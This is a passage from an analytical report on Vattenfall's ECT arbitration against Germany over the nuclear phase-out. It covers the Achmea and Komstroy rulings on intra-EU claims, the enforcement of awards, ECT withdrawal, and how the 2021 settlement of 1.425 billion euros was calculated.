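Germany used Rule 41(5) of ICSID's arbitration rules, which allows a party to object at the start that a claim is "manifestly without legal merit". The rule spares states the cost of defending hopeless cases. Bernasconi-Osterwalder and Brauch explain that such an objection will probably fail if the claim needs any detailed examination. Germany's grounds are not public. An obvious candidate is Article 21 of the ECT, which excludes most tax measures from the treaty's protection, but not taxes that amount to expropriation.

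Each side filed two written submissions on the objection, and the tribunal held a hearing in Washington on 17 and 18 June 2013. On 2 July it rejected the objection, finding that the tax claims were not manifestly without merit and needed fuller submissions from both sides, as ICSID's closing order records. This was a modest win for Vattenfall, because the ruling only allowed the tax claims to proceed, and the objection did not cover the claims about the closure itself.

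At the 2016 hearing, according to the script, Konrad still argued for Germany that the tribunal had no jurisdiction over the fuel tax. Vattenfall held that the tax also reduced the reactors' value, since a buyer would pay less for a plant whose fuel was heavily taxed. Its expert therefore calculated what the plants would have been worth in March 2011 without the tax or the 13th Amendment.

The German constitutional court then struck down the tax on different grounds. World Nuclear News' *German high court rules nuclear fuel tax illegal* reports that the court had been considering whether the federation had the power to impose such a tax at all. In 2017 it ruled that the federation did not, and that the law had been void from the beginning. *Energy & Infrastructure*, a commentary by the law firm Gleiss Lutz, estimated that the state might have to repay around 6.3 billion euros for 2011 to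 2016, with interest at 6 per cent a year. Under German law, nuclear operators could recover what they had paid with or without a treaty.

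## Could one EU country's company sue another EU government, and can it still?

In March 2018, long after the hearing, a ruling in an unrelated dispute cast doubt on the tribunal's power to hear any of Vattenfall's claims. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the highest authority on EU law, ruled that an investor from one EU country could not take another EU country to arbitration under a treaty between the two. Sweden and Germany both belong to the EU, and within a month Germany asked the tribunal to dismiss the whole case.

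The tribunal refused to dismiss Vattenfall's case. Lawyers call a treaty claim by an investor from one EU member state against another member state an intra-EU claim, and courts and arbitrators still disagree about whether such claims are valid. The CJEU holds that member states never validly agreed to arbitrate them. Arbitrators have nearly always accepted them, and courts outside the EU have mostly enforced the resulting awards.

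### The *Achmea* judgment

The case that reached the CJEU began when Slovakia barred private health insurers from distributing their profits. Achmea, a Dutch insurer that had already set up a business there, sued under a 1991 investment treaty between the Netherlands and Czechoslovakia, and in 2012 a tribunal sitting in Frankfurt awarded it about 22 million euros. Because the tribunal sat in Germany, Slovakia could ask the German courts to set the award aside. Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof, then asked the CJEU whether EU law permitted the treaty's arbitration clause.

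Two articles of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) were decisive. In Article 344, member states promise not to settle disputes about the EU treaties by any method those treaties do not provide for. Article 267 lets national courts refer questions of EU law to the CJEU, and obliges courts of last resort to do so, which keeps the law uniform across the EU. In the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2018), the judges reasoned as follows:

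- The arbitrators might have to interpret or apply EU law. The Dutch treaty told them to take account of the host country's law, and EU law is part of the law of every member state.
- They could not refer a question to the CJEU, because an arbitral tribunal is not a court of a member state.
- A national court could review their award only on narrow grounds, so a mistake about EU law might go uncorrected.

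The court concluded that EU law precluded the arbitration clause because the tribunal could get EU law wrong. Slovakia did not have to show that it had done so.

The ruling's wording left its effect on other treaties open to argument. The court ruled out clauses "such as" the Dutch one in agreements "concluded between Member States". It also said that the EU itself may join an agreement that creates a court whose decisions bind it, as long as the agreement respects the autonomy of EU law. The court noted that the EU was not a party to the Dutch treaty, but the EU was a party to the ECT, alongside its member states and many other countries.

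### Germany's late objection

Germany had been slow to argue that EU law barred the claim. The European Commission, the EU's executive, first raised the point in 2015, when the tribunal let it make a submission as a non-party. Germany asked the arbitrators to assess the Commission's arguments on their own initiative, and in August 2016 it told them that these "are not the arguments of Respondent". The government may have been reluctant because German companies used investment treaties against other EU members.

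After *Achmea*, Germany adopted the objection. It read the words "such as" in the judgment to cover every agreement that lets an investor from one member state sue another. It argued that an ECT tribunal posed the same danger because it could not refer questions to the CJEU either, and that the EU's membership of the treaty made no difference. Germany also argued that the judgment explained what the EU treaties had always meant. On this view, its offer to arbitrate in Article 26 of the ECT had never applied to a Swedish company, so Germany was not withdrawing its consent.

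Vattenfall argued that the objection came too late, six years into the case and 18 months after the hearing. The arbitrators allowed it because the judgment was a new fact that Germany could not have known earlier. They added that they would have examined the point even if Germany had not raised it.

### How the tribunal reached its decision

The arbitrators answered on 31 August 2018 in ICSID's *Decision on the Achmea Issue*. They first considered which law governed their jurisdiction, meaning their power to hear the case. Article 26(6) of the ECT requires a tribunal to decide "the issues in dispute" under the treaty and applicable rules of international law, and Germany said those rules included EU law. But the arbitrators read "issues in dispute" as the alleged breaches of the treaty's investment promises, which are in a different part of the treaty from the arbitration clause. They therefore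 concluded that Article 26(6) applied to the merits of the claim, not to their jurisdiction. To decide jurisdiction, they had to interpret Article 26 itself, using the ordinary rules of treaty interpretation in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties.

EU law could still come in through the Vienna Convention's rule on other relevant international law, which the *Philip Morris* tribunal had used to bring in police powers. Vattenfall argued that EU law was a separate legal order, not international law. The arbitrators disagreed because the EU treaties are agreements between states, and they said the CJEU's interpretation of those treaties counts as international law too.

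The arbitrators held that EU law could not change what Article 26 meant. They reasoned that interpretation starts from the ordinary meaning of the words, which outside rules can help explain but cannot replace. Otherwise, the same clause would let a Japanese company sue Germany but bar a Swedish one from doing so, although the text draws no such distinction. Every state that joined the ECT was entitled to assume that its words meant the same for everyone. The arbitrators also doubted that *Achmea* had set a clear rule for the ECT, which the judgment never mentioned. Melchior Wathelet, the advocate general who advised the CJEU in that case, had expressly distinguished the ECT from bilateral treaties.

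In its ordinary meaning, Article 26 covers disputes between a "Contracting Party" and an investor of another Contracting Party. Germany and Sweden had each joined the treaty in their own right, and Germany had given its "unconditional" consent to arbitration. The arbitrators found "not the slightest hint" of an exception for EU members.

The arbitrators also gave weight to the ECT's lack of a disconnection clause, under which EU members would apply EU law among themselves instead of the treaty. The EU often asks for such a clause when it joins a treaty alongside its members and other countries. It had obtained one in a 1988 convention on tax matters and proposed one for the ECT, but the negotiators dropped it from the draft. They did write an exception for conflicts with the treaty on Svalbard, a Norwegian archipelago. The arbitrators concluded that the negotiators had left out the disconnection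 clause deliberately and that the ECT was meant to create obligations between EU members.

This is probably the most persuasive part of the decision, but it is not conclusive. Negotiators sometimes drop a clause because they think it is unnecessary, and the Commission said this one was.

Finally, the arbitrators relied on Article 16 of the ECT, which they called a "simpler and clearer route" to the same result. Under Article 16, when states have made another agreement on the same subject, neither agreement may be read to take away an investor's more favourable rights under the other, including any right to dispute resolution. If the EU treaties banned arbitration and the ECT allowed it, the ECT was more favourable to Vattenfall and Article 16 preserved its right to sue.

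Germany replied that the EU treaties prevailed because they were later. The arbitrators answered that a specific clause such as Article 16 of the ECT displaces the general rule about later treaties, and that the substance of the two EU articles dated from the 1957 Treaty of Rome, which predates the ECT. Germany and the Commission also cited Article 351 TFEU, which preserves members' older agreements with countries outside the EU. They inferred that older agreements between members lose their force. Article 351 does not state that rule, and the arbitrators preferred the express rule in the ECT.

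Article 16 is less decisive than the arbitrators made it sound. It applies only if both treaties concern the same subject, and the arbitrators thought the ECT and the two TFEU articles did not. They applied it by assuming, for the sake of argument, that Germany was right that the subject was the same. Article 16 also applies only if the ECT gives Swedish investors rights against Germany, which was the point in dispute.

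The decision did not settle whether an award could be enforced. Germany warned that an award would be unenforceable under EU law, and that Vattenfall would break EU law by continuing the case, a breach for which Sweden, as its sole shareholder, would be responsible. The arbitrators said these matters did not affect their jurisdiction and declined to rule on them.

### The case for the Commission

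The Commission argued that Germany and Sweden, as EU members, had accepted a common legal order in which one court has the last word, and that each had to trust the other's courts to apply it. If two members could send their disputes to private arbitrators, EU law could come to mean different things in different cases. Vattenfall brought its claim under the ECT, but a dispute over a national energy law can easily raise questions about state aid or the freedom to do business across borders. The risk was also greater than in *Achmea*. German courts could review the Frankfurt award in that case on limited grounds, but no national court can review the merits or validity of an ICSID award.

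The ECT's text gives this view some support. It recognises "regional economic integration organisations", to which states have transferred some of their powers, and the EU joined as one. The treaty defines such an organisation's area as the areas of its member states, under the agreement that established it. The Commission therefore argued that a Swedish investment in Germany is within the territory of a single contracting party, the EU, and is not foreign in the treaty's sense. The EU and its members had also negotiated the ECT as a bloc. According to the Commission, they wanted energy cooperation with Russia and eastern Europe and were not trying to regulate how Germany treated Swedish companies.

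The Commission argued that if the treaties did conflict, the EU treaties should prevail. Germany and Sweden had reaffirmed them after ratifying the ECT, and two parties to a multilateral treaty may change it between themselves if this doesn't affect the other parties' rights. A Japanese investor, for example, loses nothing when a Swedish investor can no longer sue Germany. This is a good answer to at least the practical part of the tribunal's worry about uniformity.

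Another argument against intra-EU arbitration is that it treats investors unequally. Article 18 TFEU forbids discrimination by nationality, and the Bundesgerichtshof had asked whether intra-EU arbitration breached it, but the CJEU found it unnecessary to answer. Only one of Krümmel's two equal owners could seek compensation in Washington, which is hard to reconcile with a common market where companies from every member state are supposed to compete on equal terms.

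The tribunal had the better argument on the wording of the ECT. The treaty defines an area for each member state as well as for the EU, and it would be strange for it to exclude most disputes between western European countries without saying so. The Commission has a stronger case on what EU members may lawfully promise each other. But arbitrators get their authority from the ECT and EU judges get theirs from the EU treaties, so neither has to accept the other's starting point.

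### *Komstroy* and the tribunals' response

The CJEU settled the matter for EU law on 2 September 2021. By then Germany and Vattenfall had already agreed to settle.

The case came from outside the EU. A Ukrainian company was not paid for electricity it had sold that ended up in Moldova, and it won an ECT award against Moldova from a tribunal sitting in Paris. Moldova challenged the award in the French courts, which asked the CJEU whether the unpaid claim was an "investment". In *Republic of Moldova v Komstroy* (2021), the CJEU held that it was not. It also held that Article 26 does not allow investors from one EU country to take another EU country to arbitration.

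The court reasoned that the ECT was part of EU law because the EU had joined it, so a tribunal applying the treaty was necessarily interpreting EU law. It therefore treated the EU's membership as a reason to forbid arbitration, whereas Vattenfall had seen it as proof that the EU had accepted arbitration. The court added that although the ECT is multilateral, Article 26 governs relations between pairs of states, so it could be inapplicable between two EU members without affecting anyone else. A note on JD Supra points out that EU countries must still arbitrate with investors from outside the EU.

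Neither Ukraine nor Moldova was an EU member, so the CJEU could have decided the case without addressing intra-EU claims. Dashwood (2022) makes this criticism in the subtitle of *Republic of Moldova v Komstroy LCC*, which describes intra-EU arbitration as "outlawed" by obiter dictum, a remark not needed to decide the case. The objection is fair, but it has had little effect inside the EU, because the CJEU repeated its view in an opinion of June 2022 and national courts have to follow its interpretation.

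Most arbitral tribunals have continued to hear claims by investors from one EU country against another EU government. Cuatrecasas' *The EU reinforces its position against intra-EU arbitration under the ECT* (2026), a law firm's note, reports that tribunals have overwhelmingly rejected the EU's view that the Energy Charter Treaty (ECT) does not allow such claims. *Green Power v. Spain*, decided in June 2022, was the first well-known exception. Danish solar investors had brought the claim under the rules of the Stockholm Chamber of Commerce, and the tribunal held that it had no jurisdiction. Because it sat in Stockholm, Swedish law, and through it EU law, affected whether the arbitration agreement was valid. An ICSID tribunal has no legal seat in any country, which gives it a reason to decide differently.

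### Can the winner collect?

If a state refuses to pay an award, the investor needs a court that will seize the state's assets. ICSID's member states have promised to enforce its awards, but under the CJEU's judgments, EU courts must not enforce intra-EU ones. Whether the investor gets paid therefore depends heavily on where the state's assets are.

Spain has tested this question more than any other country. It offered generous payments for renewable electricity in 2007 and later cut them, and dozens of investors sued under the ECT. Charles Russell Speechlys' *Non-EU Courts on the Enforcement of Spain's Intra-EU Arbitration Awards* reports that Spain has largely blocked enforcement within the EU, but that courts in Switzerland, Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States have upheld awards against it.

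Inside the EU, a court at the tribunal's seat can annul an award made outside the ICSID system. In December 2022, a Swedish appeal court annulled a 53.3-million-euro award that the Luxembourg fund Novenergia had won against Spain. Such courts cannot annul ICSID awards, but a national court can still refuse to enforce them. In October 2026, a Belgian court sided with Spain against Blasket Renewable Investments, a fund pursuing it over renewable energy awards, and Spain recovered 75.7 million euros, according to Economía Digital's *España logra una victoria judicial en Bélgica por los laudos renovables* (2026).

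The Commission can also forbid a willing government to pay an award. EU state aid rules restrict the advantages governments may give particular companies, and the Commission considers that paying an award can be such an advantage. In March 2025 it decided that Spain's payment of a €101 million award to the investor Antin would be unlawful aid. Wolters Kluwer's *The Next Battle Over Intra-EU Awards* describes a similar investigation the Commission opened in January 2026 into a Maltese investor's €61 million award against Bulgaria.

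Spain has done much worse abroad. In May 2026 a federal judge in Washington held that precedent ruled out its argument that EU law deprived American courts of jurisdiction, according to Mealey's *Judge Won't Dismiss Petition To Confirm 22M Euro Award Against Spain* (2026). The US Supreme Court has declined to hear Spain's appeal in a group of parallel cases, though Law360's *Spain To Seek 2nd Chance In Award Enforcement Cases* reports that Spain will keep fighting them. By October, Spain had lost 13 times in American courts, according to El Español's *La Justicia de Estados Unidos suma cuatro nuevas condenas contra España* (2026).

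Later that month a court in Singapore rejected Spain's appeal over an award of 291 million euros, but 27 awards worth 1.75 billion euros remained unpaid, according to El Español's *Singapur rechaza recurso de España y confirma indemnización de 291 millones* (2026). To collect, a creditor who wins abroad must still find property that the state uses for commercial purposes, because embassies and most other public property are immune from seizure.

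Vattenfall would have faced the same difficulties if it had won an award and Germany had refused to pay. German courts would probably have refused to enforce the award, and Vattenfall would have had to look for German state assets overseas.

### RWE and Uniper against the Netherlands

German companies have also used the ECT to challenge a neighbour's energy policy. In December 2019 the Netherlands banned the use of coal to generate electricity, giving the newest plants until the end of 2029 to convert to other fuels or close. RWE and Uniper each owned one of these plants, opened only a few years earlier, and the law offered them no general compensation. Both companies filed ICSID claims in 2021. RWE, which could not bring such a claim over its German reactors, asked for about 1.4 billion euros.

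The Dutch government went to court in Germany, the companies' home country, before the arbitrators had decided whether they had jurisdiction. It relied on section 1032(2) of the German Code of Civil Procedure, which lets a party ask a court, before a tribunal has formed, to declare whether arbitration is admissible. The higher regional court in Cologne declared the claims inadmissible in September 2022, and the Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof) confirmed this approach in July 2023.

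RWE and Uniper countered that the ICSID Convention is meant to be self-contained, so that tribunals rule on their own jurisdiction and national courts stay out. The Bundesgerichtshof accepted that this would normally prevent such a declaration. But it held that EU law takes precedence between member states, and that under *Achmea* and *Komstroy* there was no valid arbitration agreement. Because German courts would have to refuse to enforce any award, it saw no reason to make the Netherlands wait for one.

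The German court could not order an ICSID tribunal to stop, but its ruling made the claims much less valuable. A Dutch court in The Hague also rejected the companies' demands for compensation in November 2022. It found that the law interfered with their property, but that they could have foreseen such a measure and had enough time to adapt.

Neither arbitration produced a decision on the merits. The German government bailed out Uniper in 2022 after Russia cut its gas supplies, on the condition that Uniper drop its claim. RWE withdrew after the Bundesgerichtshof's ruling, and its case ended in January 2024. RWE's withdrawal is the better evidence of the ruling's effect, since Uniper had other reasons to give up. Germany could not have used the same procedure against Vattenfall in 2018, because Vattenfall's tribunal had already been in place for more than five years.

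### Leaving the treaty

Court rulings limited intra-EU claims but did not affect the ECT's protections for investors from outside the EU. After a long public campaign against the treaty, several European governments decided to leave it. Germany's withdrawal took effect on 20 December 2023 and the EU's on 28 June 2025. France, Poland, Spain, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom also left.

When a country's withdrawal from the ECT takes effect, the treaty's sunset clause, Article 47(3), keeps existing investments protected for another 20 years. Germany therefore remains exposed to claims over older investments until December 2043. Italy left in 2016 and has since lost an ECT case to the British oil company Rockhopper over a ban on drilling near the Italian coast, although an ICSID committee later annulled that award.

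On 18 February 2026 the EU and every member state except Hungary signed an agreement on how to interpret the ECT, to make sure that the sunset clause did not also allow intra-EU claims to continue. The text, annexed to *Decision (EU) 2025/1904* (2025) of the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, declares that Article 26 "cannot and never could" serve as a basis for intra-EU arbitration, and that the sunset clause has no effect on such claims. Governments must tell tribunals about the agreement in pending and future cases. But they also agreed not to challenge settlements and awards that are final and already paid, so the agreement does not threaten Vattenfall's 2021 settlement.

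The agreement needed two ratifications to enter into force. The first came from Sweden, Vattenfall's home country, in March 2026 and the second from Germany in May, so it has applied between them since 25 June. France and Bulgaria had also ratified it by September, according to the Dutch government's treaty register (Treaty Database, *Agreement on the interpretation and application of the Energy Charter Treaty*, 2026).

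It is uncertain whether arbitrators will comply. In 2018 the Vattenfall tribunal wrote that it was up to EU members to remedy any conflict they saw between the ECT and EU law, and mentioned a "supplementary instrument" as one way to do so. The 2026 agreement looks like such an instrument. But the same tribunal held that Article 16 would prohibit a change that took away an investor's right to arbitrate. Investors will also argue that a sunset clause is useless if two governments can cancel it after the investment is made. The agreement should carry more weight against a new claim than against a pending one, where the investor accepted the offer to arbitrate before the governments clarified it, but an ICSID tribunal could still rule either way on a new claim.

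The countries that stayed in the ECT adopted a modernised text in December 2024, and many have applied it provisionally since September 2025 while they wait for enough ratifications. It defines indirect expropriation and fair and equitable treatment more narrowly, affirms the right to regulate, and lets members withdraw protection from fossil fuels. It also expressly excludes arbitration between members of the same regional economic organisation, an exclusion whose absence mattered so much in 2018. Arbitrators could read this addition as proof that the old text allowed intra-EU claims, though the EU insists that it only confirms they were already excluded. Germany left before the new text was adopted, so the sunset clause presumably preserves the older, broader promises for investments in Germany.

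### Who could bring the claim today?

A Swedish utility whose German reactors closed in late 2026 would have no reliable treaty claim, even if it had owned them for decades. It could file a request with ICSID, and arbitrators might accept it. But Germany could ask its own courts to declare the claim inadmissible before the tribunal formed, and could cite an agreement that Sweden has ratified. No EU court should enforce an award, and the Commission might forbid Germany to pay one. The company's only realistic way to collect would be to seize German assets in a country such as the United States. Gaffney (2026) suggests that investors in this position may look instead to contracts, domestic remedies and insurance. A Swedish state-owned company could also try the German constitutional court, which made an exception to admit Vattenfall's complaint.

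An owner from outside the EU would be in a much better position. If the company came from Switzerland or Japan and had invested in Germany before 20 December 2023, it could rely on the ECT for 20 years from that date, and *Komstroy* would not block its claim. Public ownership would not necessarily prevent a claim either. Azienda Elettrica Ticinese, a utility owned by the Swiss canton of Ticino, holds about 16 per cent of a coal plant at Lünen, and in 2023 it brought an ICSID claim against Germany over the law phasing out coal power.

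British investors now also count as investors from outside the EU. Poland tried to overturn an ECT award to the British investors behind a blocked coal mine, but the Singapore International Commercial Court rejected the attempt in *DNZ v DOA and another* (2026). The law firm Paul Weiss explains that EU law did not override Poland's treaty obligations in a Singapore court.

An EU group that had long held its German plant through a Swiss subsidiary might be able to bring a claim through that subsidiary, because under the ECT a company's nationality depends on where it is organised. But tribunals have rejected claims by investors who moved their holdings after a dispute was foreseeable in order to gain treaty protection.

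No investor of any nationality can bring an ECT claim over an investment made in Germany after 20 December 2023. A foreign owner would need another treaty between Germany and its home state.

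## How was the 2021 compensation calculated?

Vattenfall asked the arbitrators for about 4.7 billion euros and in 2021 accepted 1.425 billion from the German government. The two sums were calculated differently, so the smaller one is not a discount on the larger. In the arbitration, Vattenfall claimed what its reactors would have been worth in March 2011 if Germany had not intervened. The settlement covered only the electricity that Vattenfall could no longer produce under its 2002 allowances, because Germany's constitutional court had ruled that the state had to compensate for that loss.

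### The sum Vattenfall claimed

The exact figure was 4,675,903,975.32 euros plus interest. A Bundestag paper attributes it to the federal government, and the government of Lower Saxony repeated it in *Schiedsgerichtsklage gegen Atomausstieg*, its answer to a question in the state parliament (Niedersächsischer Landtag). Vattenfall wanted interest at 4 percentage points above Libor, then a benchmark rate for loans between banks.

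Other accounts gave higher figures. *Costs rise in Vattenfall lawsuit over German government's nuclear phase-out* (Appunn, 2020) put the claim at 6 billion euros, and *Vattenfall vs. Germany* (Boué, 2021) put it at up to 7 billion. Interest probably accounts for the difference. The 4 percentage points alone would add about 187 million euros a year, bringing the claim to roughly 6.5 billion after ten years, before compounding.

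The size of the claim also depended on the date used to value the reactors. Under Article 13 of the ECT, compensation for an expropriation is the investment's fair market value immediately before news of the measure could affect it. Vattenfall used 14 March 2011, three days after the tsunami. On that day its reactors still had the extra electricity quantities granted in 2010, and nobody knew that German wholesale electricity prices would fall for several years. Valuing the reactors with hindsight would probably have produced a smaller sum.

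In October 2018 the tribunal sent the parties eight questions, the last about damages. According to ICSID's closing order, Germany later complained that Vattenfall was still calculating from 14 March 2011 and ignoring the date set under Question 8, so that question evidently called for a different date.

Within three weeks of the tribunal's questions, Germany asked ICSID to remove all three arbitrators, arguing among other things that their questioning favoured Vattenfall, according to a government answer in Deutscher Bundestag (2020). ICSID rejected this request and a second one in 2020. Vattenfall proposed in May 2019 that the tribunal drop Question 8 and decide the case on the older evidence. The tribunal refused to drop the question and held a week-long video hearing on it in November 2020.

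Meanwhile, Vattenfall lowered its claim six times between August 2019 and January 2021. Five of the reductions followed sales of unused electricity quantities, which reduced its loss. The Krümmel partnership sold 39 terawatt-hours of these quantities, starting in 2019, to PreussenElektra, E.ON's nuclear subsidiary. The other reduction followed a sale of salvaged parts.

### What the constitutional court required

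The court's judgment of December 2016 mostly favoured the government. According to the German headnotes in Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Die Dreizehnte Novelle des Atomgesetzes ist im Wesentlichen mit dem Grundgesetz vereinbar* (2016), parliament could speed up the phase-out and cancel the 2010 extension without paying for the lost electricity. The law was also not an expropriation as German law defines the term, but the court found two faults in it.

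The more expensive one concerned the 2002 quantities that Vattenfall and RWE could not use in their own reactors. E.ON and EnBW, the fourth nuclear utility, had more capacity than they needed. Vattenfall's *Stellungnahme* (2021), the company's comments on the draft settlement law, cites the court's finding that Vattenfall would lose almost a third of its original allotment. This was about 66 per cent of what it had left when the law changed. The court considered the loss especially serious because the 2002 quantities were part of a transitional arrangement that the owners had particular reason to rely on.

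The law's other fault was that it did not compensate owners for investments they had made in their reactors in reliance on the 2010 extension. The government later counted investments made from 28 October 2010, when the Bundestag voted for the extension, to 16 March 2011. The start date is a few weeks before the date of the extension law.

Parliament had until 30 June 2018 to fix both faults. For the unusable electricity, it could let particular reactors run longer, guarantee that owners could transfer their quantities on reasonable terms, or pay compensation. The court did not set an amount and said compensation need not equal the full value of the owners' losses.

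In the 16th Amendment of July 2018, Parliament chose to compensate the owners. It would pay them for any electricity they had neither produced nor transferred by the end of 2022, provided they had seriously tried to sell it on reasonable terms. The government expected this to cost in the high hundreds of millions of euros.

In September 2020 the constitutional court held that the 16th Amendment had never come into force. It was to take effect only once the European Commission had approved it or formally declared approval unnecessary, and the Commission had done neither. The court added that the amendment would not have been good enough anyway, for two main reasons:

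- Owners had to try to sell without knowing which terms counted as reasonable. They could accept a price that might be too low, or refuse it and risk getting nothing. Vattenfall's position was worse still because E.ON was essentially the only buyer.
- The law limited payment to half of Krümmel's leftover electricity, to match Vattenfall's share, but the money would go to the partnership that ran the plant. If the partnership then had to split it with E.ON, Vattenfall would get compensation for only a quarter of the leftover electricity.

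Bundesregierung's *Referentenentwurf für ein Achtzehntes Gesetz zur Änderung des Atomgesetzes* (2021), the draft of the next attempt at a compensation law, explains why the government wanted an agreement. The court had not said how to divide the rights to two jointly owned reactors when only one owner deserved compensation. Any law that the companies had not accepted would probably end up in court again, which would take several more years.

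### The settlement in numbers

The government and the four utilities signed a contract on 25 March 2021. Its text is in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Öffentlich-rechtlicher Vertrag über die Zahlung eines finanziellen Ausgleichs aufgrund des beschleunigten Atomausstiegs* (2021). The contract took effect with the 18th Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act, which gave the companies a statutory right to the payments.

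Most of Vattenfall's money was for Krümmel. The contract measures electricity in gigawatt-hours (GWh), a thousandth of a terawatt-hour, and Vattenfall's comments on the draft law explain how it arrived at the quantity:

1. On 6 August 2011, when the 13th Amendment took effect, Krümmel had 88,245.11 GWh of its 2002 allowance left. Vattenfall owned half the plant, so its share was 44,122.555 GWh.
2. Vattenfall could use 3,100 GWh of this at Brokdorf, through its 20 per cent stake, before that reactor closed at the end of 2021. This left 41,022.555 GWh.
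3. PreussenElektra agreed to buy 13,000 GWh for E.ON's reactors, which left 28,022.555 GWh that nobody would use.

Germany paid 33.22 euros for each megawatt-hour that nobody would use. PreussenElektra paid 13.92 euros per megawatt-hour for the part it bought, so Germany added 19.30 euros per megawatt-hour to bring Vattenfall's total to 33.22. For Brunsbüttel, of which Vattenfall owned two thirds, the unusable share was 7,333.113 GWh.

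| Recipient | Reason for payment | Quantity (GWh) | Euros per MWh | Million euros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vattenfall | Brunsbüttel, unusable electricity | 7,333.113 | 33.22 | 243.6 |
| Vattenfall | Krümmel, unusable electricity | 28,022.555 | 33.22 | 930.9 |
| Vattenfall | Krümmel, top-up on the sale to PreussenElektra | 13,000 | 19.30 | 250.9 |
| RWE | Mülheim-Kärlich, unusable electricity | 25,900 | 33.22 | 860.4 |
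| EnBW | Investments made in reliance on the extension | – | – | 80.0 |
| E.ON (PreussenElektra) | Investments made in reliance on the extension | – | – | 42.5 |
| RWE | Investments made in reliance on the extension | – | – | 20.0 |
| Total | | | | 2,428.3 |

The three payments to Vattenfall add up to 1,425.4 million euros. PreussenElektra paid it another 181 million for the 13,000 GWh, so Vattenfall's announcement, *Understanding to terminate disputes on German nuclear phase out*, gives a total of 1,606 million before tax.

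The contract also undid the earlier sales from Krümmel. E.ON had argued in a Hamburg court that it should not have to pay for half of the plant's electricity because that half was already its own. This was largely the outcome under the contract, which counted 37 of the 39 terawatt-hours already transferred as E.ON's own share and the other 2 as Vattenfall's, for use at Brokdorf. The Krümmel partnership had to repay the purchase price without interest. Each owner therefore ended up with half of the quantity, and Germany compensated only Vattenfall's half. For the purposes of the contract, this settled the problem of E.ON's half, which had also troubled the arbitrators.

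Vattenfall got nothing for the extra quantities granted in 2010, which probably explains much of the gap between the claim and the payment. Its shares in the extra quantities of Brunsbüttel, Krümmel and Brokdorf came to nearly 119 terawatt-hours. At 33.22 euros per megawatt-hour, they would have added about 3.9 billion euros. This is only a rough figure, because the reactors would have produced much of that electricity many years later, and money earned later is worth less today. Vattenfall also received nothing for the roughly 700 million euros it said it had invested in Brunsbüttel and Krümmel.

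### Where the 33.22 euros came from

The environment ministry explained the rate in BMU (2021), a report to a parliamentary committee. It was meant to equal the profit that Vattenfall and RWE could have made if they had been able to produce the electricity. The ministry based the calculation on a typical generator:

- It took an average electricity price from current spot and futures markets, since power plant operators usually sell part of their output at short notice and part in advance.
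- It subtracted costs, using data from a nuclear plant that was still running.
- It calculated the yearly cash surplus after tax, adding back expenses such as depreciation that reduce profit on paper without costing any cash that year.
- It converted the yearly surpluses into a single present value per megawatt-hour, which came to 23.25 euros after tax.

At an assumed tax rate of 30 per cent, a company needs 33.22 euros before tax to keep 23.25. The accounting firm Warth & Klein Grant Thornton reviewed the calculation for the government and found the method consistent and the result appropriate.

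According to Vattenfall, the same rate was meant to give it what its competitor E.ON could earn from 2019 to 2022 by generating E.ON's own share of the Krümmel and Brunsbüttel electricity in other reactors.

This method made the condition of Vattenfall's reactors irrelevant, so nobody had to estimate Krümmel's chance of a restart, whereas the arbitrators would have had to. A transferable allowance can be valuable even if the reactor it came from never runs again, since another reactor can use it. Germany paid RWE the same rate for the allowance from its Mülheim-Kärlich plant, which had produced nothing since 1988.

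The negotiators did not use the actual market price of 27.83 euros per megawatt-hour, which Vattenfall and PreussenElektra had agreed on in 2019. Vattenfall argued that this price was too low to measure compensation, because E.ON could largely dictate it and the 2018 law had put pressure on Vattenfall to sell. That argument is reasonable, and the court had made similar points about E.ON's power as a buyer. But the calculation behind the figure of 33.22 euros remained unpublished while parliament was considering the bill, so outsiders could not check it in detail.

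### Was it too much or too little?

In *Zur Höhe der Ausgleichszahlung für nicht mehr verstrombare Strommengen* (2021), Irrek, a professor of energy management, tried to reconstruct the rate from public data, but his estimates were well below it. He took an average electricity price of 43.11 euros per megawatt-hour for August 2011 to the end of 2022 and subtracted cash costs of 27.52 euros, which he estimated from the accounts of the Brokdorf plant. The result, 15.59 euros, is less than half of what Germany paid per megawatt-hour. Two other ways of counting costs gave him between 13.73 and 24.47 euros. If 15.59 euros is right, Germany overpaid Vattenfall and RWE by about 1.3 billion euros in all.

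Irrek called this a rough estimate, and it may overstate costs by a large amount. His cost figures come from 2011 to 2016, when the nuclear fuel tax was in force. He left out 2017 partly because credits related to the tax distorted that year's accounts, which suggests that the earlier costs include the tax. Since operators could later reclaim the tax, it should not count as a cost. Without it, the estimated profit would be higher and the gap smaller. He also used prices going back to 2011, whereas the government used current ones.

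His legal point is stronger, because the 2020 ruling criticised the conditions and limits in the 2018 law, not the level of payment, and the court had already said that compensation need not cover full value. A rate below 33.22 might therefore have satisfied the constitution. About a week before Irrek's paper, the ministry had argued that parliament had wide discretion over the amount and that the payment did not exceed what the constitution required.

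PreussenElektra bought 13,000 GWh of allowance from Vattenfall at 13.92 euros per megawatt-hour, while the compensation rate was 33.22 euros. If the allowance was really worth 33.22 euros to a company with a running reactor, PreussenElektra got a bargain, and taxpayers covered the 250.9 million euros it did not pay. If the true value was closer to 13.92 euros, the compensation rate was too high for everyone. In the contract, the parties state only that PreussenElektra would not pay more and Vattenfall would not accept less. The price is weak evidence of value because PreussenElektra was in effect the only buyer, but for the same reason the government might have pressed it to pay more.

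Boué, an arbitration lawyer in London, thought the settlement too generous for a different reason. In Boué's view, the government paid after Vattenfall had lost its leverage. On 3 March 2021, two days before the government announced the deal, an adviser to the EU's highest court had argued that EU law barred claims under the ECT by investors from one EU country against another. An award for Vattenfall might therefore have been impossible to enforce.

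The constitutional court had twice found that Germany owed Vattenfall a remedy under the German constitution, and Germany would still have owed it without the arbitration. The objection is therefore wrong to treat the 1.425 billion euros as the price of ending the arbitration. Boué also conceded that Vattenfall could not have expected much more than 1.4 billion euros even if it had won the arbitration.

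Vattenfall called the payment "conservative" but acceptable, and complained mainly about interest. The contract treats any claim to interest since 6 August 2011 as settled, and the ministry said the payments took interest into account. Vattenfall objected to similar wording in the draft law, saying that the calculation included no interest from 2011 and that the companies had accepted this only as part of the whole package. Ten years of simple interest at 4 per cent on 1.425 billion euros would have come to 570 million euros.

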